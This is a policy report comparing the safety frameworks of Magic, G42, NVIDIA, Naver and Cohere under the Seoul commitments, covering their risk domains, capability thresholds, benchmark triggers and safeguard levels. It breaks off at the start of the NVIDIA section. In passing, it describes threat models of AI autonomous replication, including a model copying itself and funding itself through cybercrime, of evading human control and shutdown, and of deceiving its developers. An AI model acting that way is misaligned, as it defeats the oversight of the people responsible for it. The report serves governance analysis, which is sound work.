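# Which risks G42, NVIDIA, Naver, Magic and other smaller signatories of the Seoul commitments chose to cover

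## The Seoul commitments and the risks most frameworks name

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge that sixteen AI companies made in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit and announced the pledge (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a document on how a company finds, assesses and limits severe risks from its most advanced models.

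Companies title these documents differently. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, NVIDIA has a Frontier AI Risk Assessment, and the startup Magic has an AGI Readiness Policy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. This report calls all of these documents frameworks.

A company writing a framework has to decide early which risks to cover. That choice shapes much of the rest of the framework, because a company tests its models for the harms it has named and seldom for others. Five of the less prominent signatories, Magic, G42, NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere, made noticeably different choices, which the wording of the Seoul commitments allowed.

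### What the signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) archives the full text of the pledge, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four concern risk. Signatories agree to assess a model's risks across its life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to monitor how close a model is to them. They also agree to explain which protections will keep the risk below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or release the model. The remaining paragraphs cover better methods, internal responsibility, openness to the public and the role of outsiders.

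The Seoul commitments centre on "severe risks" but do not define the term, give an example or list the dangers it covers. They do not mention biological weapons or loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. They mention cybersecurity only as something companies should invest in to protect their own unreleased models from theft.

The signatories accepted conditions on how they set their risk thresholds. The thresholds should reflect input from "trusted actors", including the companies' home governments, and be in line with international agreements those governments have joined. Companies should explain how they arrived at the thresholds, give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk, and make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each company may still choose which risks to cover.

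Two definitions at the end of the Seoul commitments matter more to a small developer than to a large one. The first allows a company to base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or "deployment contexts", meaning the settings where customers use the model. A company that sells to businesses can therefore build its framework around use, and pay less attention to what the most malicious users could do with a model, while still following the wording of the pledge. The second definition limits the whole pledge to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, this leaves a company whose models trail the leaders with very little to assess.

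The ministers at the same summit were more specific than the companies. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, and gives building biological and chemical weapons as its example. The agreement placed no duty on companies, but it showed them the kind of risk governments had in mind.

### Who signed and who published

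Cohere, G42 and Naver were among the original sixteen signatories, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, that NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, bringing the total to twenty.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the five smaller signatories. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, is not a neutral observer, since it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and later advised G42 on one. Its comparison is nevertheless the most detailed of its kind.

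*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review with a panel from 30 countries, found that at least twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also covered twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not kept their promise to publish a framework, which also leaves twelve. Those eight include IBM and Samsung, which have published documents of a different kind.

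Not all twelve documents were written in response to the Seoul commitments, though. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, and Magic, a San Francisco startup that trains models to write software, published its policy well before it signed any commitments. Magic's policy was public by early July 2024, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered it in his newsletter (Clark (2024), in *Import AI 378*). Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine and trains its own language models, also published its framework in 2024 and replaced its list of risks in July 2026.

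The other three frameworks appeared around the Paris deadline. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology holding group with business in government, healthcare, energy, finance and space, announced its framework on 6 February 2025 (G42, 2025). Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, dated its framework February 2025. NVIDIA, the Californian company that designs the chips much of the industry uses to train its models, also releases open models, such as the Nemotron family. Its framework was out by March 2025, when METR (2025) included it in an earlier edition of the comparison.

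### From a danger to a rule

Three terms recur in these documents. A risk domain is a kind of harm that a company names for assessment, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. A threat model describes how an AI system could lead to a particular severe harm, including who would do what and with what help from the system. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

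Anthropic's policy, in the version that METR compared, shows how a domain, a threat model and a threshold fit together. The domain is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the threat model, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to make and deploy such a weapon. The threshold is the point at which the model could help them significantly. Once a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic must apply stricter security and release measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls rules of this form "if-then commitments".

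Under these rules, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections around new models in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues recount, their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The companies acted without proof that the models would do so, and only because all three had already listed biology among the risks they covered.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the most explicit account of how developers can choose which risks to cover. The Forum is an industry body whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how a model might contribute, or they can start from a model's capabilities and ask what harm could follow.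 The Forum recommends doing both, using forecasting studies, outside experts and tabletop exercises to turn a broad worry into a scenario in which particular people perform particular tasks.

The Forum then gives four features that mark out the risks for which a framework is especially valuable:

- The model adds to the danger and is not just a similarly effective substitute for existing tools such as a search engine.
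- The harm would be severe and large, with many people seriously hurt or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- The harm could come at once, or be impossible to reverse once it starts.

The first of these is harder to apply than it looks because "adds to the danger" needs a baseline. Anthropic measured its models' initial risk against the world of 2023. Meta asks whether a model allows outcomes that existing tools, including rival models, do not. A fixed baseline becomes awkward when competitors release dangerous models. With a moving baseline, many small additions can each pass as negligible while the total risk grows, which the Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum leaves open which baseline to use.

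### The usual list

According to the Forum, consensus was emerging in June 2025 around three risk domains. The first is CBRN weapons, where the main concern is models that give poorly resourced people abilities once confined to a few well-resourced actors. The second is advanced cyberattacks, especially against critical infrastructure. The third is advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes systems that pursue aims their makers never intended and systems that improve themselves quickly, for example by automating AI research. The Forum concedes that this third domain has no historical precedent and no settled method of assessment.

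This was a consensus among six large American companies, and even they did not all cover all three domains. The Forum says only that each member's framework includes risks from at least two. None of the five smaller signatories belonged to the Forum.

METR compared all twelve frameworks and arrived at a similar list. The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research and development (AI R&D), in which a model does the work of expert AI researchers and so speeds up the whole field. Some companies also consider large-scale persuasion, deception of a model's own developers, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running.

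The three most common risks vary in how many frameworks name them. Of the twelve entries in METR's table, all but Cohere's list biological or CBRN weapons. Ten list cyberattack, and Cohere's comes close with malware. Only six list AI R&D, mainly those of the largest developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon), plus Magic, a startup that wants to automate programming.

METR's entries for the five smaller signatories, lightly shortened, were these in December 2025:

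| Company | Threat models covered, by METR's comparison (December 2025) |
|---|---|
| Magic | Cyberoffence; AI R&D; autonomous replication and adaptation; biological weapons assistance |
| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity |
| NVIDIA | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale. Risk categories also depend on capabilities, intended use and autonomy |
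| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weaponisation |
| Cohere | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) |

Magic lists all the usual risks and one more, while G42 leaves one out. The other three companies' entries are harder to compare because they are different kinds of thing. Naver names two broad categories, and one of them, "misuse" (deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm), could include most of the risks the other companies list separately. Cohere's entries are harms that its business customers might cause or suffer, as METR notes.

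According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a minority of frameworks cover discrimination and child sexual exploitation. Both would probably fail the Forum's fourth test. Discrimination by an automated hiring tool, for example, can hurt many people, but it builds up over time, and somebody can notice and correct it. A company that adopts the Forum's tests will end up with something like the Forum's list, so NVIDIA and Cohere evidently used different criteria.

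The frameworks also differ in what it means to cover a risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Magic and G42 cover a risk by stating a level of ability that triggers new safeguards, while the other three cover it more loosely, by naming the harm and having some procedure for dealing with it. NVIDIA and Magic cover the same number of domains in the table, but that number is a poor guide to how either would treat a dangerous model.

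The corresponding table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a third entry for G42, on autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. G42 lists those as "potential future additions" in its own summary of the framework, so METR's shorter entry is correct.

The table also shows the frameworks only as they stood in December 2025. Naver and several of the large developers have rewritten theirs since then. METR lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, 3.0 to 3.4, that came after the one it compared. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with producing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

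## Magic: four threat models for a developer of coding models

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy covers "at least" four threat models, which leaves room for additions. Cyberattack and automated AI research are risks a reader might expect from a company that trains models to write software. The policy also lists autonomous replication and, "potentially", biological weapons assistance.

### The four thresholds

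For each threat model Magic gives a level of ability that would call for strong safeguards. It calls these levels illustrative, because in 2024 it had not yet built the tests that would detect them. As METR quotes them, they are:

- Cyberoffence: the model is effective in real operations. In one of Magic's examples, it cuts a malicious expert's cost of breaking critical infrastructure, or of finding new zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker), by at least ten times. In another, it opens up classified information that was previously out of reach, from a major government. In the last, a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.
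- AI R&D: the model dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, or can replace high-level machine learning researchers.
- Autonomous replication: given its own weights (its trained parameters) and a prompt to do so, the model could keep itself running through cybercrime and spend the proceeds on any number of copies.
- Biological weapons: the model gives expert-level guidance, with which a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent or an expert could make a new biological threat.

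The cyber threshold is the most concrete of the four, and more concrete than those of some larger companies. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared still listed cyber as a capability to watch, with no threshold attached. Magic's figures could in principle be tested, for example by paying experts to look for flaws with and without the model and comparing the cost. But Magic gives no baseline year for the tenfold fall. As rival models make flaws cheaper to find, it becomes less clear what the fall should be measured against, a problem the Frontier Model Forum left open. Magic also doesn't put a number on "substantial chance".

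Magic set a single, high threshold for AI R&D, close to the upper of Anthropic's two. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and its upper one was a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. A model that replaced junior researchers but not senior ones would have passed Anthropic's lower threshold but could still fall short of Magic's.

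Magic's replication threshold depends on what the model could do if somebody gave it its weights and told it to spread. The threshold is about ability, so the motive could come from a criminal. Magic can therefore cover replication without taking a view on whether models will ever try to escape their developers, a question on which other frameworks differ.

### Why coding skill leads to these risks

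Three of the four risks follow fairly directly from skill at programming. Attackers break into systems by finding mistakes in code and writing programs that exploit them, and a model that can debug a large codebase has much of the skill needed to do this. In its 2024 framework, which METR excerpted, Google DeepMind likewise expected better programming and tool use to help amateurs through the difficult steps of a cyberattack.

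AI research is also largely programming. According to METR, language models already help with tasks such as generating training data, designing reward functions (the rules that score a model's behaviour during training) and writing ordinary code. Sequoia Capital, one of Magic's investors, describes the company's goal as automating AI research and code generation, so it would have been odd for Magic to leave AI R&D off its list.

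Replication draws on the same skills. A model that copies itself has to obtain servers, install itself on them, keep running and pay the bills. In Magic's version the money comes from cybercrime, which ties replication to hacking, although petty fraud takes far less skill than an attack on a power grid. In August 2024 METR found that existing models had made limited progress on tasks of this kind. It warned that once a model capable of them had its own weights, people might find it hard to shut down and hard to tell which other systems it could reach. The ministerial statement from the Seoul summit also discussed autonomous replication among its severe risks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute treats self-replication as one of the abilities a model would need to evade human control, and the institute tests for it.

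Making a pathogen, by contrast, takes knowledge of organisms and laboratory skill, which people don't acquire by learning to program. A model trained mostly on code might know very little that would help, which is presumably why Magic wrote "potentially".

There are two reasons to doubt the hedge. Developers of coding models usually also train them on a great deal of general text, which includes biology. Magic's models can also take in biology from the user. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) describes models built to reason over up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of user-supplied text, or about 750 novels or ten million lines of code. Magic intended this space for a customer's code and documentation, but a user could fill it with biology papers, and the model would then depend much less on what it had learned in training. Papers do not teach laboratory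 technique, so "potentially" may have been fair for the small models Magic had in 2024, but it looks less justified for a large general model.

### A coding score as the trigger

Magic did not promise to test for any of these abilities straight away. Its models were well behind the leaders, so it used a cheap coding test as the signal to start building the expensive ones. The policy sets out this order of events:

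1. Magic's engineers, possibly with outside advisers, score its models on public and private coding benchmarks. A member of staff reports the scores to the board every quarter.
2. If a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of competitive programming problems, at the end of a training run, the engineers must tell the company's leaders and board immediately. Magic must then write a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards into its policy, before substantial further development or any public release.
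3. If those tests are not ready by the time a model passes the score, Magic halts development until they are.
4. Before it releases any model that beats the current frontier in coding, Magic runs the tests and makes sure it has sufficient protection in place.
5. If the risk in any of the four threat models passes a "red-line", Magic adopts its safety measures. In the worst case it delays or pauses development until it has contained the danger.

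The halt in step 3 is the firmest promise here, because Magic itself loses out if it has not prepared. Its promise to protect the model weights is weaker. Magic says it will harden its security, following recommendations from the research organisation RAND, "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in the threat models. But it also says that its other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its outputs, generally work only while the weights are secure. Magic would therefore start hardening its security when it already had a model worth stealing.

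METR compares frameworks on nine common elements and credits Magic with seven. One of the two missing is a condition for halting deployment, which seems harsh, since Magic does require safeguards before wide release if its tests show danger. The other is capability elicitation, which means making a serious effort to get a model's best performance by fine-tuning it, improving its prompts and giving it tools. METR warns that tests without this effort can badly underestimate a model. This gap directly affects the trigger, because a Magic model could score 45% in a plain test and do much better once users had worked on it.

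### Whether the 50% trigger still works

Magic's 50% trigger made sense in mid-2024. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* reports that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best coding models in the world, solved 48.8% of LiveCodeBench problems dated April to June 2024 on the first attempt. The trigger was just above that score, so passing it meant that Magic had roughly caught up with the best coding models.

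A score of 50% no longer means that. The leading models of 2026 are far better programmers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would all clear 50% easily, as would many models well behind them, so the threshold doesn't distinguish current frontier models from each other or from ordinary ones.

An outdated threshold like this makes Magic's rule stricter. If Magic reached the 2024 frontier today, it would have to finish its safety tests or halt over a model no better at coding than many already available. Magic anticipated this problem by allowing its board to raise the threshold, with input from outside security and safety advisers, if public evidence shows that models above it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk.

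The promise to test before release has the opposite weakness. It applies to models that beat the "current frontier" of coding, which keeps moving. A model that only equalled its best rival would not trigger the promise, however dangerous the rivals had become. The 50% rule covers this gap while it stands, but if the board raised the threshold a long way, much more would depend on the promise to test before release.

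LiveCodeBench also does not match what Magic is trying to build. It consists of short, self-contained puzzles. Magic wants models that take in a whole codebase, and it has described inference-time compute as the next frontier, with a customer spending $100 and ten minutes on a single problem. A model could be mediocre at puzzles and very good at finding a flaw that spans forty files of unfamiliar code, which is the skill that matters for cyberoffence.

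### METR's template for companies behind the frontier

METR wrote its template for developers like Magic, whose models trail the best ones and who cannot justify a large testing programme. The template is a draft with blanks for a company to fill in, and its plan is similar to Magic's, with cheap tests now and thorough ones later.

A company using the template runs only the less intensive tests while three conditions hold. Its models must score below a general capability threshold, set on benchmarks of question-answering, mathematics and programming, and below "pre-hazard" thresholds, each tied to a particular danger. The company must also not have specially trained them on chemical or biological data. Once any condition fails, the company moves to what METR calls Frontier Measures, with intensive tests and matching safeguards.

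The template differs from Magic's policy mainly in its pre-hazard thresholds. It lists LiveCodeBench as an example test only for AI R&D. For cyberoffence it suggests eyeballvul, which tests whether a model can spot known vulnerabilities in real code, or a similar benchmark. For biology it suggests questions about laboratory protocols. By the time METR drew up the template, models were close to experts on such questions. On ProtocolQA, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1%, and on BioLP-Bench, the average expert scored 38.4% and OpenAI's o1 33%. Under Magic's policy, a model that was strong in biology but poor at coding would not trigger any action.

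METR also advises companies to set pre-hazard thresholds well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models it lists, because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for danger. Magic's 50% threshold was above the leading model's score, so by METR's standard it would have given a late warning even in 2024.

The template also involves outsiders more. The company publishes its benchmark scores with each model release and shares them with a third-party auditor every three to six months, along with forecasts of how much training compute would take it past the thresholds. Magic sends its quarterly report to its own board. After the switch to Frontier Measures, the company must repeat its full evaluation whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and every six months regardless. It must have the security for a dangerous model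 in place before it develops that model, whereas Magic waits for evidence of proficiency.

Still, Magic committed to a number, whereas METR's template left every threshold blank. A company that adopted the template could fill the blanks with scores too high to matter.

### What Magic has built since

When Magic wrote its policy, its models were far from reaching the trigger. In August 2024 it announced LTM-2-mini, its first model with a 100-million-token context, and described a separate prototype trained to edit code. The prototype built a calculator with a custom interface framework it had seen only in its prompt, and added a password-strength meter to an open-source project without help. The prototype was several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models, and Magic said that its ability to write code was "not good enough yet". Magic published HashHop for others to use, a test of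 whether models can follow chains of random strings through a very long text. The company then had 23 staff, 8,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and $515 million in funding. It compared the care that advanced AI deserves to that of the nuclear industry, and was looking for a head of security.

Two years later, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026) describes a training method more than ten times as efficient as those used for the leading open-weight base models. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to act as an assistant or programmer. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, for around $0.5 million. It then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text.

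A coding model built on a base this strong would almost certainly score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, although these results measure text prediction and so do not give a LiveCodeBench score. The tenfold increase alone would call for a new evaluation under METR's Frontier Measures, which set the limit at fourfold. The results also weaken the assumption that a company with little money must be far from the frontier.

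Magic does not appear to have updated its policy as of December 2025. In August 2024, METR described the policy as a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models without first testing them for dangerous capabilities and putting safeguards in place. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the same 50% trigger, thresholds still labelled illustrative, and a promise to publish the full set of safeguards once the policy was complete. About seventeen months after the policy appeared, Magic still had only an intention to develop the dangerous-capability tests. If Magic has since trained one of its September 2026 models to write code, its policy requires it to have those tests ready before it goes much further.

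## G42: thresholds for biology and cyber, with autonomy left for later

G42's February 2025 framework sets thresholds for only two risk domains, biology and cyber. For each, G42 named the tests that would detect a dangerous model and the safeguards that would follow, whereas Magic set four thresholds but put off the tests. The framework contains all nine of METR's common elements, according to METR, which advised G42 on the drafting. The only other companies with all nine are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which are much larger developers.

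### The two thresholds

A model crosses G42's biology threshold if it could enable someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. It also crosses the threshold if it could help design novel biological weapons capable of substantially more damage.

The part about beginners resembles most companies' thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), frameworks typically base this threshold on whether a model gives people with little scientific training significant help towards a biological threat, beyond what they could get from other resources. G42's wording omits that comparison. Read literally, it could cover a model that only repeated a good textbook, which makes the threshold stricter than the usual one but also harder to apply.

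Other companies treat the two biological dangers as different levels of severity. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it helps novices make known threats and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. "Critical" models require safeguards even during development. G42 put both dangers under one threshold with one set of safeguards. Until G42 rewrote its framework, a model that could help design a new and far deadlier pathogen would get no more protection than one that helped a novice make a known one.

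A model crosses G42's cyber threshold if it automates powerful cyberattacks on "unsecured or secured targets" and could do critical damage that way. Every target is one or the other, so the threshold depends on what counts as automating and what counts as critical damage, and G42 gives no figure for either. Magic, by contrast, named a tenfold fall in cost and a budget of $1 million. Magic's threshold also covers a model that makes a human expert much cheaper to employ as an attacker without running the attack itself. G42's wording seems to leave out such models.

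G42's cyber threshold includes attacks on unsecured targets, which makes it low. OpenAI's "High" level for automated attacks requires "reasonably hardened targets". Malicious software has attacked unprotected machines automatically for decades without AI. The WannaCry worm spread through unpatched Windows computers in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. G42 doesn't say how much a model would have to add to what such software already does.

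### Biological design tools

G42's clause about novel weapons covers biological design tools, which none of the other biology passages that METR collected mention. These are specialised models that scientists train on data such as DNA, proteins or chemical molecules, and use to predict how biological systems behave or to design new ones. G42's threshold allows for both the main risk from language models, which is that they help people who know little biology, and the main risk from design tools, which is that they extend what experts can make.

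The abilities that make these tools useful also make them dangerous. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the American security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the example of tools that predict how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. These predictions can guide vaccine development, but somebody could also use them to design a more harmful variant.

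Biological risk matters more to G42 than to most signatories, because its companies work in healthcare and molecular biology. Its framework includes separate tests for what it calls Bio-Chem models. G42 first tests how well they predict and simulate complex biological interactions, measuring them against new research. In deeper tests, it checks whether they can help design harmful substances. G42 acknowledges that less research exists on evaluating these models than on evaluating language models, and calls it "critical" to develop new measures for them.

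The safeguards fit these tools less well. G42's own summary lists real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and detection of unusual behaviour as the deployment safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold. Prompt filters suit chatbots, where users have to describe what they want. A design tool may receive only a protein sequence and a property to improve, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker could submit nearly the same input. Controlling who may use the tool looks more promising. NTI proposes tiers of access according to risk, which would also give developers a basis for overseeing how people use their tools.

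### From a test result to a safeguard level

G42 starts with tests that are easy to run. For language models in biology, it names LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills, and WMDP-Bio, whose multiple-choice questions serve as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. For cyber, it names Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition tasks, and eyeballvul, which also appears in METR's template.

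If a G42 model scores below an outside organisation's model that evaluators have found to be "definitively below" the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. If the results are inconclusive, G42 studies the model in depth. In biology, it compares the model's answers about weapons development with those of experts. "More ambitiously", it would have people carry out realistic but safe laboratory experiments with and without a language model's help, a comparison that the threshold itself does not include. In cyber, it tests whether the model can break into secured targets in a safe environment. G42 also monitors models after release to spot any that have reached a threshold.

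The presumption saves a company behind the frontier a lot of work, because it can rely on another developer's evaluation. But it requires a reference model that is clearly safe, and only models some way behind the leaders now qualify. The models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put under stronger protections in 2025 cannot serve as references in biology. As G42's models improve, they will surpass the remaining references and need full tests. The rule should therefore hold up better than Magic's promise to test models that beat the current frontier.

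Unlike Magic, G42 promises to elicit a model's capabilities before judging it, including by overcoming its refusals. It also says it "may" test models in the language they were built for, such as Arabic or Hindi. A requirement would be better, because an Arabic model could do poorly on questions in English and well on the same questions in Arabic.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that G42 does not say what score on any of these tests would be concerning. This is the framework's main weakness, because outsiders have to trust the company's judgement. Magic's 50% trigger is out of date, but outsiders can check whether a model has passed it.

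The safeguards are divided into two scales, each with four levels. Deployment levels limit what users can do with a product, and security levels protect the model from theft.

| Level | What deployment safeguards must achieve | What security must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new on account of catastrophic abilities | Nothing new; open-source release is possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get CBRN weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
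| 3 | The model withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round its rules) | Weights and key algorithmic secrets withstand concerted theft attempts with state support |
| 4 | The model withstands concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Weights withstand concerted theft attempts with state support |

Either threshold requires level 2 on both the deployment and security scales, and G42 must have those safeguards in place before a model reaches the threshold. If G42 can't achieve the deployment level, it must restrict the model's release. If it can't achieve the security level, it must pause work on making the model more capable, which makes sense because a dangerous model can be stolen even if it is never released. The security requirement also rules out an open-weight release of any model that crosses a threshold, because publishing the weights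 would make level 2 security pointless.

G42 has set no threshold that triggers level 3 or 4. It promises that once a model reaches a threshold, it will define a more advanced one that requires stronger safeguards, such as level 3. For now, the only defined step is from ordinary protection to level 2, and G42 would have to design the next one while already holding a dangerous model. The top two security levels are also hard to tell apart. Both must withstand state-backed theft, and only the description of level 3 mentions algorithmic secrets. In its summary, G42 lists specific measures for level 3, including encryption and approval of access by several people, but describes level 4 only as "maximum security measures".

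G42's Level 2 deployment safeguards cover more risks than the biology and cyber thresholds that trigger them. They must block advice on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also block misinformation campaigns, fraud material and illicit images. But a model that was good at chemical weapons and weak in biology and hacking would cross neither threshold, so G42 would not have to add any of these safeguards.

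### Why G42 stopped at two domains

G42's initial risk analysis identified several areas of concern, including biology, cybersecurity and "autonomous operations in specialized fields". G42 then refined the list with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management and later scored this framework. They prioritized capabilities by potential impact and by how feasibly G42 could measure and monitor them, and the final list did not include autonomy.

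G42 has described its thresholds inconsistently. Its press release announced "clear capability thresholds" for biological threats, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and "autonomous decision-making risks". On the same day, Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* that the risk analysis had covered autonomous operations and would lead to mitigation measures, so readers would also have expected a third threshold. But in the framework, G42 says only that it "may also add thresholds" for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation, and the summary calls them "potential future additions". The press release is wrong on this point, because the framework is the document that binds G42's staff.

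G42 uses "autonomous operation" to mean an AI system that can make "unsupervised decisions with critical implications", particularly in healthcare or defence. Magic is concerned instead with a model that copies itself across servers. In G42's case, a hospital could let a fairly weak model decide which patients to treat first, and the danger would come from the hospital's choice and the model's mistakes. A capability threshold for this is hard to write because almost any model can make a decision if someone lets it. This may be why autonomy scored badly on feasibility, although G42 does not explain its reasoning. Advanced manipulation, which G42 describes as influencing people's behaviour or decisions on a large scale, is closer to an ability a company could test for.

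G42 does give autonomous decisions some scrutiny. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a committee that must approve sensitive or high-risk uses before release, and a design principle that users should be able to override automated decisions when necessary. A hospital system would go through that review however capable its model was. This approach probably works better than a threshold for risks that depend on how people use a system. But it is separate from the framework's safeguard levels, so a finding about autonomy would not trigger a particular level of protection or a pause in development.

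G42's unexplained omissions are more troubling. Stelling and colleagues criticise it for not explaining why it left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and AI R&D, and for not saying how much impact or measurability a capability needs to be included. Difficulty of measurement cannot fully explain the omission of AI R&D, since METR points to public benchmarks, such as MLE-bench and RE-Bench, that test models on machine learning work. G42 may have thought its models were too far behind to automate AI research, which would have been a reasonable argument in early 2025, but it did not make that argument, and it does not list AI R&D among its possible additions.

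G42 expects to reconsider its list of risks at its regular internal reviews and its annual external one, looking at near misses at G42 or elsewhere in the industry, advice from trusted outside experts, and changes in industry standards. A governance board of four senior staff proposes changes to the framework, and the executive leadership committee approves them.

The European Union has since published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in July 2025. As METR quotes it, the Code requires signatories to consider four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. G42's thresholds cover all of cyber offence but only the biological part of CBRN. G42 defers manipulation, and it includes loss of control neither in its thresholds nor among the risks it defers. It says that it classifies its AI systems in line with the EU's AI Act, so by its own criteria it has good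 reason to reconsider both manipulation and loss of control.

### The X-Risks Leaderboard and G42's later reporting

Alongside the framework, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform meant to put the framework into practice. It measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, using a safety test suite that G42 built at its subsidiary Inception. Andrew Jackson, who led the governance board, was also Inception's chief executive.

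The leaderboard covers chemistry, but the framework sets no threshold for it, so a model could get an alarming chemistry result without G42's rules requiring any response. The overlap with WMDP may explain the difference, since the full benchmark has sections on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and G42 already uses the biology section. G42 could evidently measure chemical risk when it published the framework, so it is hard to argue that it left out chemical weapons because it had no feasible way to test for them.

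G42 published its first transparency report in October 2025, eight months after the framework. The report covers the group's whole responsible AI programme, with 23 initiatives, new repositories for tracking models and risk assessments, and basic training that 92% of full-time staff had completed. In it, G42 repeats the claim that it has thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks" and adds that each threshold requires set deployment and security levels. But G42 has not set a threshold for autonomy, so no deployment or security levels can be tied to one.

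The report says little about whether the framework works in practice. It gives no model's results on the biology or cyber tests and no model's safeguard level, and it does not mention the X-Risks Leaderboard. Its evaluation section presents MEDIC, which assesses language models for clinical use, and AraGen, which ranks models on Arabic writing tasks. Both seem useful, but neither would show that a model was close to helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. The press release gives no leaderboard scores, so G42's two main public accounts of the framework contain no test results for its risk domains.

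Under the framework's timetable, G42 had six months to set up governance and basic security, and another six to expand its safeguards, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and monitoring. The transparency report describes most of the governance as in place, though the governance board now appears as a committee that also handles sensitive uses. External audits were still only planned.

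G42 does not appear to have revised the framework or added a domain since. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the original two thresholds, and G42's web page for the framework mentions no newer version. The first annual external review was due by February 2026, but G42 does not appear to have published the findings.

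## NVIDIA: risk scored by use, capability and autonomy

G42 put off setting a threshold for autonomous operation, where the danger depends mostly on what a customer lets a system do. NVIDIA built its framework around that kind of danger. Its engineers rate a product by where customers will use it, what it can do and how autonomously it acts, and the rating determines how much scrutiny the product gets. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that NVIDIA has applied since August 2025.

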